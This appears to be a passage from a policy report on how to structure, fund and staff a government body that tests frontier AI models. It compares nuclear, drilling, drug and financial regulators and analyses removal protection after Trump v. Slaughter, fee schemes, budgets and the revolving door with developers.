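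The agency's files would attract spies. They could include untested weaknesses in several companies' models, results on weapons and perhaps the weights themselves, so a thief would need to break into only one place. Governments have a poor record of protecting sensitive files. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken the background-check records of about 21.5 million people. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, the agency that would review models under the American AI Security Act. Within weeks the WannaCry attack used one of them to disrupt hospitals in Britain.

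The safest way for an agency to protect a model's weights is never to collect them. Testers can work on the developer's machines, and the FRONTIER Act lets companies insist that auditors read documents on the premises and take no copies. But the developer then controls the computers, and could in principle watch the testers and learn what they are looking for. An agency can reduce this risk by bringing its secret test questions on its own hardware and connecting to the model from there. It would still have to store its results, and a result that shows how to defeat a model's safeguards is valuable to a thief until the developer fixes the weakness.

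## Where the body sits in government and who can dismiss its head

Whether officials use their power to demand documents or withdraw a model depends partly on who can dismiss them and partly on whether their organisation is also supposed to help the industry grow.

### Promoting and policing the same industry

When growth and safety conflict, an official responsible for both has more to show for favouring growth, because it shows up every year in output, jobs and revenue, while success in safety is an accident that doesn't happen. The legal scholar Eric Biber argued in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) that agencies with several goals tend to neglect the ones that are hard to measure and conflict with the main one. The United States has twice split an agency for this reason, and Japan has done so once.

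Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to encourage companies to build nuclear power plants and also make sure the plants were safe. At public hearings that began in 1972, the commission's engineers testified that they doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work, and critics accused the commission of suppressing such doubts. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and split its work between a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency, which took over research and promotion.

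Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential inquiry under John Kemeny found in 1979 that some of the old commission's promotional attitude survived at the NRC, where much of the staff had come from that commission. It also concluded that the NRC, as it then was, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. The United States has had no comparable reactor accident since, but that can't be credited to the 1974 split alone, because after the inquiry the NRC changed its rules and the industry set up its own inspection body.

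The US Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties from them and policed the safety of their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. The national commission that investigated found that revenue had come before safety for years and that the service lacked the training and resources to oversee deepwater drilling. The Interior Department split the service into an office to collect money, a bureau to lease the seabed and a bureau to enforce safety.

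The investigators had asked for a safety agency whose director had a fixed term and protection from political interference, but the new safety bureau reported to the same assistant secretary as the leasing bureau. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that the restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how the bureau investigated incidents and enforced rules. Three years later, under a new president, the bureau relaxed safety rules it had written in response to the disaster.

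Christopher Carrigan, in *Structured to Fail?* (2017), doubts that conflicting missions were the main problem. He argues that the service's safety staff already worked largely apart from its revenue collectors, and that its leniency reflected what Congress and successive presidents wanted. If he is right, a separate safety bureau under the same politicians would have been lenient too.

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the two. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, an inquiry commissioned by the Japanese parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off the plant's power, and NISA had not made the company act. The inquiry also found that the regulators had come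 to depend on the companies, which knew more about the plants.

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, which sits under the environment ministry, replaced NISA in 2012. Its five members need parliament's consent, and a rule restricts staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. It has been much tougher than NISA. It barred TEPCO from running its largest plant for more than two years because of security failures, and in 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart. Japan also wrote much stricter safety rules and had just suffered a catastrophe, so the regulator's separation from those ministries is only part of the explanation.

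Separation seems to have helped most where it went furthest, although three cases can't prove this. Separation removes a superior who has a reason to object to a safety order, but it doesn't give a regulator expertise or protect it from a whole government that wants the industry to grow.

### AI bodies in departments that promote AI

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, whose job is to help American companies sell their products. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it in 2025, he promised, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025).

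The department's handling of AI chips shows how the conflict can arise, because it both promotes American technology and decides which chips companies may export. Lau and colleagues report that, according to records released in November 2026, it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. They also cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and nobody has shown that commercial interests decided the matter. But a safety finding against a large developer would go to the same secretary who oversees both technology promotion and chip exports.

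Britain's institute is in a similar position. Its parent department is responsible for attracting AI investment. On the day it renamed the institute in February 2025, the department also signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Any conflict of interest at the institute or CAISI would affect decisions about what to test and publish, which are easier to influence quietly than decisions about licences or fines.

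The EU AI Office most resembles the old US Atomic Energy Commission, because it both promotes AI and has binding powers to regulate it. The decision that created the Office also requires it to encourage innovation, and some of its units work on research and the adoption of AI. The European Commission, which houses the Office, is independent of national governments. But it has promised to make Europe competitive in AI, and ordering the withdrawal of a popular model would hurt the companies it wants to help.

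Congress has so far leaned towards keeping the American body in the Commerce Department. In June 2026 a House panel advanced Jay Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Under the bill text from the House Science Committee (2026), the commerce secretary would set up the body, named the Center for AI Security and Innovation, through an under secretary for "Standards and Innovation".

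A regulator can sit under a department that doesn't promote its industry abroad, even if that department isn't an obvious home for it. When Britain turned its nuclear safety inspectorate into a public corporation in 2014, the government put it under the Department for Work and Pensions instead of the energy ministry. An AI safety body could likewise sit under a department responsible for public safety. It would lose some daily contact with the officials who write AI policy, and it would need staff who understand the technology wherever it sat.

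### Appointing and dismissing the head

Moving the body does little good if a minister can still replace its head for making an unwelcome decision. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) attributes the independence of agencies such as the US Federal Reserve to rules on appointment and removal, incentives that differ from those of the party in power, and a professional culture. He wanted AI companies to give their internal safety teams similar protection from their chief executives.

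A single head can decide quickly, and everyone knows whom to blame. A commission is slower, but a government that wants to control it must replace several people. The Kemeny inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident thought the five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had managed the agency so badly that they should be replaced by a single administrator, whom the president could dismiss. President Carter kept the commission and strengthened its chair.

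Staggered terms prevent a new government from filling every seat at once. Suppose a commission has n seats with terms of L years, and the terms end at regular intervals. In T years a president can fill

n × T/L

seats without dismissing anyone. That is more than half the seats if L is less than 2T, so terms must be longer than about eight years to keep a one-term president from appointing a majority. The NRC has five seats and five-year terms, which gives a president four appointments in four years. The Federal Reserve's board has seven seats and 14-year terms, which gives him two. Members often leave early, so presidents usually get more appointments than the formula predicts.

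A fixed term gives the head of an agency little protection if they can be dismissed before it ends. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017 after less than four years. Removal protection limits dismissal to stated causes, which in American law are usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A non-renewable term also helps, because a head who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it.

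A legislature can share the power to appoint and dismiss an agency's head. In Britain, the chancellor needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts. Parliament could apply the same arrangement to the AI Security Institute, though it would first have to establish the institute in law.

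### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress has had much less freedom than the British Parliament to protect agency heads from dismissal since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in March 2025 because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove her only for one of the usual three causes, and he didn't claim any of them.

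The Court held that this protection was unconstitutional. The Constitution gives executive power to the president, so in the majority's view he must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him. The justices overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that Congress had relied on for 90 years to protect the heads of independent commissions.

Chief Justice Roberts classed three of the FTC's powers as executive: making binding rules, investigating companies and deciding their cases itself, and suing them in federal court. A strong AI safety body would need at least one of these powers, so the president could almost certainly dismiss its head at will, whether Congress chose a commission or a single director. The Court had already struck down protection from dismissal for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020.

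The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, the Court voted five to four, according to Ballotpedia, to block Trump from removing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, until her lawsuit ends. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls that ruling narrow because it concerned the administration's failure to let her argue her case. The Fed's protection rests on its resemblance to the national banks of the early republic, and an AI agency has no comparable predecessor.

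The ruling concerns only federal officials. A governor's control over a state regulator depends on the state's constitution, so a state such as New York could still limit when the head of its AI office can be dismissed, if its constitution allows it.

### What protection Congress can still give

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the options Congress still has. The Senate can insist on confirming the head. Congress can require a quorum, a minimum number of members who must be present before a commission acts. It can also require more than a simple majority of votes, so that a commission with members from both parties can't act without a vote from the minority party.

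These rules restrain a commission, but they also let a president stop it from acting by creating vacancies. After Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had too few members to decide cases for most of that year. If an AI commission lost its quorum, developers could keep releasing models while nobody had authority to issue orders. Congress could reduce this risk by letting staff continue inspections and receive incident reports without a quorum.

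Senate confirmation has a weakness too, because a president can usually fill a vacant post with an acting official for months. Independent commissions are generally an exception, since a seat stays empty until the Senate confirms somebody. Congress also cannot copy the British rule on dismissal. In 1926 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before a president could remove a postmaster, and *Slaughter* reaffirmed that decision.

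Congress could require the president to give it 30 days' notice of a dismissal, with reasons, as the law on inspectors general does. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving this notice, and a federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. Such a rule at least makes a dismissal public and gives critics grounds to sue, though courts have yet to decide whether it is constitutional after *Slaughter*.

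Two kinds of official might still get real removal protection. The first is an official below the top of a department, whom the Constitution calls an inferior officer. The Court has twice let Congress restrict the removal of such officers, but the Congressional Research Service points out that *Slaughter* puts this in doubt. In one of those cases, *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court accepted limits on dismissing a prosecutor who investigated senior members of the government. *A President Unbound*, a critique of *Slaughter* on the California Law Review's website, recounts that the justices recalled earlier reasoning that a president who can dismiss commissioners at will has a "coercive influence" over them. The Court later described the exception as covering officers with limited duties and no policymaking authority. It would be unlikely to cover the head of the FRONTIER Act's scheme, who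 would write rules for the whole industry.

The other is the head of a body that only investigates and reports. *Slaughter* contrasts the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only help Congress to legislate. The Court did not decide whether Congress can protect officials who have only such powers. But Congress could try to protect them by creating an office in the legislative branch that tests models and publishes its findings, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) does for public spending. The head of the GAO has a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him.

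American law therefore gives the head of an AI safety body more protection from dismissal when the body has less power over companies. The history of anti-corruption agencies suggests that bodies with strong powers need more protection, since Indonesia's commission and Ukraine's bureau provoked attacks by using theirs.

Congress should also expect a court that finds part of a law unconstitutional to strike out only that part. If Congress gave an agency wide powers because its head was protected from dismissal, the agency could then lose the protection and keep the powers. The law could prevent this by making certain powers lapse if a court removes the protection, though that would be drastic for a body meant to stop disasters.

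### Measuring independence

Fabrizio Gilardi, a political scientist, devised the best-known measure of formal independence in 2002 to compare European regulators. He asked 21 questions about the law behind each agency and scored every answer from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence). The questions fall into five groups:

- the status of the agency's head
- the status of its board members
- its relationship with government and parliament
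- its control over money, staff and internal organisation
- its share of the power to regulate

He averaged the scores within each group and then averaged the five groups. For example, dismissal scores 1 if it is impossible, 0.67 if the law allows it only for reasons unrelated to policy, 0.33 if the law does not mention it, and 0 if the appointer can dismiss the head at will. A term of more than eight years scores 1, a five-year term scores 0.6, and no fixed term scores 0.

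In the table, the author applies Gilardi's questions about the head to CAISI as it stands in December 2026, as an illustration. Gilardi did not score any AI body.

| Question about the head | Answer for CAISI | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How long is the term? | No fixed term | 0 |
| Who appoints the head? | One minister, the commerce secretary | 0 |
| When can the head lose the job? | At the appointer's discretion | 0 |
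| May the head hold another government post? | Yes, the acting director also runs NIST | 0 |
| Can the head be reappointed? | No limit | 0 |
| Must the head be independent? | No such requirement | 0 |

CAISI has no board, so that group drops out. It depends on the department for its money and staff, and it can only advise, which gives 0 in two more groups. In the group on government and parliament, three of the four questions also score 0. The fourth asks about formal obligations to parliament, and CAISI scores 1 because no statute imposes any. That group averages 0.25, and the total is

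(0 + 0.25 + 0 + 0)/4 ≈ 0.06

CAISI's single point is misleading. The center has no obligations to Congress only because Congress never established it. If Congress required an annual report by law, the score on that question would fall to 0.67, even though the law would make the center harder to abolish. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop criticised the equal weights in 2012 and proposed a statistical method to estimate how informative each legal provision is about independence.

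It is harder to tell whether formal independence makes an agency independent in practice. In 2007, Martino Maggetti compared 16 regulators in Western Europe and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Older agencies and those with close ties to regulators abroad tended to have more freedom than their statutes suggested. In 2013, Hanretty and Koop studied a much larger group of countries, treating turnover among agency heads as a sign of political control. They found that formal independence helped, though the rule of law and the number of politicians who could block a change also mattered. The larger study is better evidence that the law has some effect on average, but Maggetti's shows that there are many exceptions.

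Politicians can also respond to legal protection against dismissal by appointing loyal people. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik examined more than 700 senior appointments at regulators in 16 Western European countries in 2015. People with ties to a governing party were more likely to get jobs at agencies with more formal independence. A minister who can't dismiss the head later has a stronger reason to appoint an ally, so protection against dismissal needs to come with rules on appointment.

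### The case against independence

The majority in *Slaughter* argued that independent agencies weaken democratic accountability, because voters can punish a president for a bad decision only if he controls the people who made it. The justices also argued that independence from the president doesn't free an agency from politics, because members of Congress gain influence over it instead. Accountability is a more serious question for an AI safety body because it could block a product that millions of people use.

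Advocates of independence can reply that voters can't punish anyone for a decision they don't know about. A president who dismisses the head of a testing body for an alarming result may prevent the public from ever seeing it. Protection from dismissal also leaves other forms of accountability in place. Rost borrows three conditions for accountability from the scholar Mark Bovens: others can observe what an official does, a competent body can make the official justify it, and that body can impose consequences. An official with removal protection can meet the first two by publishing findings and answering to a legislature. The third is weaker, which is a problem when the official is incompetent but hasn't done anything bad enough to count as cause for removal.

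Another objection is that commissions are slow, because commissioners have to meet, argue and vote. The Commerce Department needed no vote to impose its export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, and it lifted them by the end of the month. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes demands from lawmakers of both parties to know the legal basis, and a lawsuit from a company called Legion LegalTech. The episode supports both sides, because the government acted fast but without a clear procedure. The NRC has had a workable compromise since Three Mile Island, under which its chair can act alone in an emergency while the full commission decides ordinary policy.

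Judging whether a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons requires classified information, and intelligence officials may hesitate to share it with people outside the president's control. President Trump's June order assigned classified benchmarking of models to the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments. But the NRC has long used intelligence about possible attackers to set security rules for nuclear plants, so an independent body can work with classified information if its staff have clearances and the law requires other agencies to cooperate.

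These objections are strongest against an independent body that can order a shutdown, and much weaker against one that reports test results. Governments could therefore separate the two jobs. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes the causes, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides what airlines must do about them. The regulator needs to be required to respond to the findings in public, or it may ignore them. The arrangement also remains vulnerable to presidential dismissals after *Slaughter*. Trump had already dismissed Alvin Brown, a member of the safety board, in May 2025.

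### A nuclear-style commission or an assistant secretary

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent oversight body license the developers of advanced AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the natural American model for such a body. It sits outside the departments that promote nuclear power. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

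Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would instead put a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary of commerce in charge. The July text gave the job to an under secretary, a more senior official, but let the commerce secretary make the appointment, according to Trahan's office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that every other under secretary of commerce needs a presidential nomination and Senate approval. Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by the end of November.

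| | Commission modelled on the NRC | Trahan's assistant secretary |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Outside the departments | Inside Commerce, which promotes AI |
| Appointment | President and Senate, with limits on party | President and Senate |
| Dismissal after *Slaughter* | Very probably at will | At will |
| Effect of vacancies | May lose its quorum | An acting official can usually step in |
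| Speed | Slower, unless the chair has emergency powers | Faster |

Before *Slaughter*, the commission would have had a clear advantage because its members could refuse a president and keep their jobs. Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without stating a cause in June 2025, and the ruling makes such dismissals very hard to challenge. A president who wants control of a commission must still remove several members and find replacements the Senate will accept. Requiring members from both parties also puts people inside the agency who can object publicly before they are dismissed.

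Trahan's version would be quicker to set up and could take over CAISI's staff without moving them to a new agency. Senate confirmation would let senators ask how the nominee would treat a developer the White House favours. But the assistant secretary would report to a commerce secretary who also wants American AI companies to sell as much as possible, and confirmation would not remove that conflict. Congress could keep the single head and Senate confirmation but place the office outside Commerce. *Slaughter* limits Congress's control over dismissals but still lets it decide where an agency sits.

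## Who pays for the body and who works in it

A government can weaken an agency by giving it too little money to hire people who understand the technology, even without dismissing its head or changing its powers. The source of the money matters too, because whoever provides it can threaten to stop.

### Four sources of money

| Source | Who can cut it | What it tempts the agency to do |
|---|---|---|
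| Yearly appropriations | The legislature, and the officials who draft the budget | Favour work that the politicians in charge want |
| Fees on developers | The legislature, and developers if they can avoid paying | Treat the companies as customers |
| A share of fines | Nobody directly, but income falls when companies obey the law or win in court | Pursue cases that pay well instead of the most dangerous ones |
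| A standing fund | The legislature by changing the law, or a head who doesn't draw the money | Ignore complaints about its mistakes |

CAISI depends on yearly appropriations, and its last budget request shows how an agency adapts to them. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out a plan to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. It lists speeding up innovation, the adoption of American AI abroad and American "marketplace dominance" as the first purpose, and testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats as the second. An agency that asks for money on these grounds will find it awkward to publish a result that hurts an American developer's sales. The same request would cut funding by about 14% for NIST's laboratories, whose measurement experts CAISI can call on.

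Funding an AI safety body from a share of its fines would cost taxpayers nothing, but it could skew which cases the body pursues. The best evidence comes from American police forces, which can often keep part of the property they seize in drug cases. *Finders Keepers* (Baicker and Jacobson, 2007) found that police put more effort into drug cases when they could keep more of the proceeds, and that local governments then took back much of the gain by cutting police budgets. An AI safety body's income would also be erratic, since one enormous fine might pay for several years and be followed by nothing. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has a sensible compromise, keeping enough of its fines to cover the cost of enforcement and passing the rest to the Treasury.

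### What drug companies pay the FDA

In the late 1980s drug companies often waited more than two years for the FDA to decide on a new drug, because it had too few reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge the companies fees. Every five years FDA officials negotiate with the industry over what the fees will pay for and how quickly reviewers will work, and Congress then renews the law. The current agreement runs until September 2027.

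The FDA starts from the total revenue R that the law allows, adjusted for inflation and workload. It aims to raise a fifth of R from the N applications it expects and the rest from a yearly charge on P approved products:

application fee = 0.2 × R/N

yearly product fee = 0.8 × R/P

In fiscal 2026 the FDA charged drug companies about $4.68 million for an application with clinical data and about $442,000 a year per product. Fees of all kinds pay for roughly two thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. The FDA may collect them only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set level, so that Congress can't simply replace public money with industry fees.

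The fees sped up drug approvals. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. It also found that safety problems had led companies to withdraw about 3.5% of drugs approved after the law and 3.1% of those approved before it, a difference too small to mean much.

Later studies disagree about safety. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from earlier access to drugs and lost at most 56,000 from unsafe ones. In the same year, Mary Olson found that drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious side effects. The review deadlines that Carpenter and colleagues linked to later safety problems were also part of the bargain with industry. Faster review probably did some harm, but more likely because of the deadlines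 than because reviewers felt grateful to the companies.

The fees also distorted what the FDA worked on. For the first ten years it could spend them only on reviewing drugs before approval, so it had to rely on appropriations to look for side effects in drugs already on sale. An AI safety body whose fees cover only tests before release could likewise have plenty of testers and nobody to read incident reports.

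Drug companies pay fees to the FDA because they can't sell a drug without its approval, and a better-staffed FDA gets their products on sale sooner. An AI developer that can release its model without approval has no such reason to pay, and charging it for voluntary testing would encourage it to refuse the tests. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by attaching its fee to compulsory registration.

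The small number of developers is a harder problem to solve. If six companies split a budget of $100 million equally, each pays about $17 million and provides a sixth of the agency's income. If one of them stops training frontier models, the agency loses that sixth or has to charge the other five $20 million each. Hundreds of companies share the cost of drug review, so the FDA can displease any one of them without risking much of its income.

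### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's standing fund

Congress tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from yearly budget fights when it created the bureau in 2010. The director tells the Federal Reserve how much the bureau needs, and the Fed pays up to 12% of its own 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Lenders challenged this arrangement, and the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in May 2024.

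In February 2025 Russell Vought, the new acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, told the Fed that he needed no money for the next quarter. He argued that the bureau already had about $712 million and should spend that first. That July, Congress lowered the cap on the bureau's funding from the Fed from 12% to 6.5%, which at the time cut it from about $823 million a year to about $446 million. In November the Justice Department argued that the Fed could pay the bureau only out of profits, and that the Fed had none. A federal judge rejected that reading of the law in December, and in January 2026 Vought asked the Fed for $145 million.

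The fund worked as long as the threat came from Congress's yearly budget. It protected much less against a director who did not want the money, and after *Slaughter* a president can install such a director at any time. For an AI safety body, Congress could require a fixed quarterly payment that the head does not have to request. The head might still leave the money unspent, but it would be there for a successor, and the growing balance would make the neglect easy to see. Congress would also have to find a source for the payments, since no institution like the Fed earns money from AI.

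### FINRA and the Hassabis plan

FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms, is a non-profit company outside the government that charges compulsory fees. Firms that deal in securities with the public generally have to join, and their fees depend mainly on their revenue, the size of their staff and the trades they make. FINRA inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and hears appeals. More than 3,000 firms belong, and FINRA spends over $1 billion a year.

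On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would have to pay for excellent researchers and a lot of computing. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them to be released in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

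Sam Altman called the plan "thoughtful" and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). Dario Amodei preferred a tougher approach, with a federal agency, like the one for aviation, that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

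*US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* (Eastland and Cook) reported that week that the White House chief of staff was already reviewing a related plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The new regulator would report to the SEC, but it was unclear who would fund it or what the SEC would do about AI companies that had not yet gone public.

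Officials circulated a draft executive order, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal story republished in Hindustan Times, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk then each told President Trump that they opposed an industry-funded regulator. They worried about who would run it and that it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set it up, and at the end of September he instead hosted the signing of the voluntary accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the accord's controls do not appear to apply to the wider industry.

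Zuckerberg and Musk's worry about concentrated power is fair, although both run competing AI companies and so had their own reasons to object. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so it does not depend on any three of them for its money or experts. In AI, the largest developers could supply most of the money and experts, and the rules they helped to write would also bind their smaller rivals.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept the FINRA model but want to split the work by who pays for it. Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, and Vinh Nguyen held a similar post at the NSA. They argue that AI companies should not fund decisions about what "safe" and "tested" mean, because company-funded evaluation is like issuers paying for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They want companies to pay instead for testing tools that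 every evaluator could use, while separate public-interest institutions run the tests.

FINRA's safeguard is a board with more public members than industry members. Nguyen and colleagues doubt this is enough, since public members can acquire conflicts of interest after they join. They would also use multi-year agreements to link each company's funding for the body with access to its models, including unreleased ones. A company could then not quietly withdraw its funding while continuing to give access, or the reverse.

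Their split is better than Hassabis's arrangement, in which the companies being tested would provide most of the funding for the body that sets the tests. It is also affordable, because writing standards takes skilled people but little computing. They are less clear about who would pay the evaluators. One organisation they suggest for the job, the Center for Democracy & Technology, has long taken donations from technology companies. Publicly funded standard-setters would still have to learn much of what they know from the developers.

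### Budgets against the size of the job

| Body | Money per year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| CAISI | $10 million | No figure in its budget documents |
| EU AI Office | About €46.5 million when it started | More than 125 in 2025 |

The European figure includes the units that promote AI, so it overstates the office's capacity to supervise models. The Associated Press story in La Nación puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If an employee costs $250,000 a year with benefits and office space, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing.

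CAISI received the same $10 million in each of the previous two fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Almost everyone in Congress who has spoken about the sum thinks it is too small. The bill that the House science committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Roll Call reported that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because he could not yet say what the center needed. FedScoop noted that his June draft with Lori Trahan also proposed $100 million a year, for three years. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

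Even $100 million would have to cover a lot of work. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) gives the center's director at least 17 duties, from testing foreign models to finding ways to label AI-generated images.

Reuters reported in 2025 that OpenAI had spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of that year, or about $37 million a day. At that rate, OpenAI would spend CAISI's yearly budget in six and a half hours and $100 million in less than three days. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so an agency doesn't need to match these sums. Developers' spending on safety tests would be a better comparison, but they don't publish it.

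In *Public vs Private Bodies* (July 2024), Merlin Stein and four co-authors compared auditing in nine settings, including nuclear safety and the life sciences, and concluded that a public body auditing advanced AI in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees. They proposed that public staff run the most sensitive tests, which require access to a model's inner workings, and that supervised private firms do much of the rest.

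The estimate of "hundreds" of staff is a rough guess by analogy, and it is more than two years old. Testers now also have to check AI agents, though software can do more of the checking. At $250,000 a person, 300 staff would cost $75 million, leaving $25 million of Obernolte's $100 million for computing and everything else. His figure is about right for the low end of the estimate, while the $20 million in the committee's bill would pay for 80 people at most.

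### Pay, secondments and clearances

The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000. Frontier developers often advertise research jobs at more than $300,000, not counting shares that may be worth much more. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that this makes experts in testing especially hard to recruit.

Governments can exempt technical staff from the usual pay limits. The British institute has advertised jobs at up to about £145,000, well above normal civil service pay. The June draft would let CAISI pay "critical technical experts" more than the normal federal maximum, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The committee's bill limits the exemption to 15 people, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove that cap too, but withdrew it.

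The SEC's history suggests that better pay helps an agency keep its staff. About a third of its staff left between 1998 and 2000, and in 2002 Congress let it pay more than the ordinary federal scale. Turnover then fell, although the end of the dot-com boom had also left its lawyers with fewer outside jobs. No government can match the shares that AI developers offer their employees, so an AI safety body also has to attract people who want to do public work for a few years.

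Kratsios wants experts to serve short "tours of duty", which keep an agency's knowledge fresh. But someone on loan from a developer shouldn't judge that developer's model or a competitor's. Nguyen and colleagues would have companies lend people to build shared testing tools, while the government trains permanent evaluators through scholarships that require a period of public service. American law already lets universities and non-profits, but not ordinary companies, lend staff to federal agencies.

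Losing a few senior people also badly weakens a small body. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. An official there blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move might help the White House understand AI, but it would take experienced managers from an office that already lacked a permanent director.

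Classified work narrows the choice of staff further. A top secret clearance in the United States took about eight months on average in 2025. The government also rarely lets foreign citizens see classified material, and many of the best AI researchers in America are foreign. An agency can limit this problem by requiring clearance only for jobs that need it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a small cleared group pass on what intelligence agencies know about threats, so that most testers can work with unclassified material.

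### When testers leave for the developers

Staff already move between AI companies and government safety institutes. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind, and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI some years before he led safety work at the American institute. People like them know where to look for problems. The usual worry is about moves the other way, since institute staff may be lenient towards a company they hope will hire them.

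Research on other regulators gives mixed results. In a 2015 study of 336 SEC lawyers, Ed deHaan and colleagues found that those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in their SEC cases, perhaps because winning can impress a future employer. They also found signs of leniency in a smaller group. In banking, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found in 2014 that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict, which suggests that banks hired them for their knowledge of the rules rather than to reward leniency.

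Patent examiners behaved worse. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that those patents tended to be of lower quality. Model testers are more like patent examiners than SEC lawyers, because they make technical judgements about a particular company, often without publicity, and may want to work there. A bad approval may also take years to come to light, if it ever does.

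US federal employees must already withdraw from matters that affect a company if they own its shares or are negotiating with it for a job. Recruits from AI developers may find the rule on shares hard to satisfy, because shares in a private company are difficult to sell. The rule on job negotiations does not cover a tester who hopes for an offer but has not begun talks. An agency could reduce that tester's temptation to favor the company by assigning testers to models at random and having a second person check the raw results.

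A long ban on joining developers would deter good applicants, since few other employers need the same skills. A short paid waiting period is more realistic. If an agency of 300 people lost 45 a year, all to developers, and paid each $100,000 to wait six months, it would spend $4.5 million a year, or 4.5% of a $100 million budget. During the wait, some of the confidential information they had about rival models would go out of date.

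## Auditors of developers and auditors of the agency

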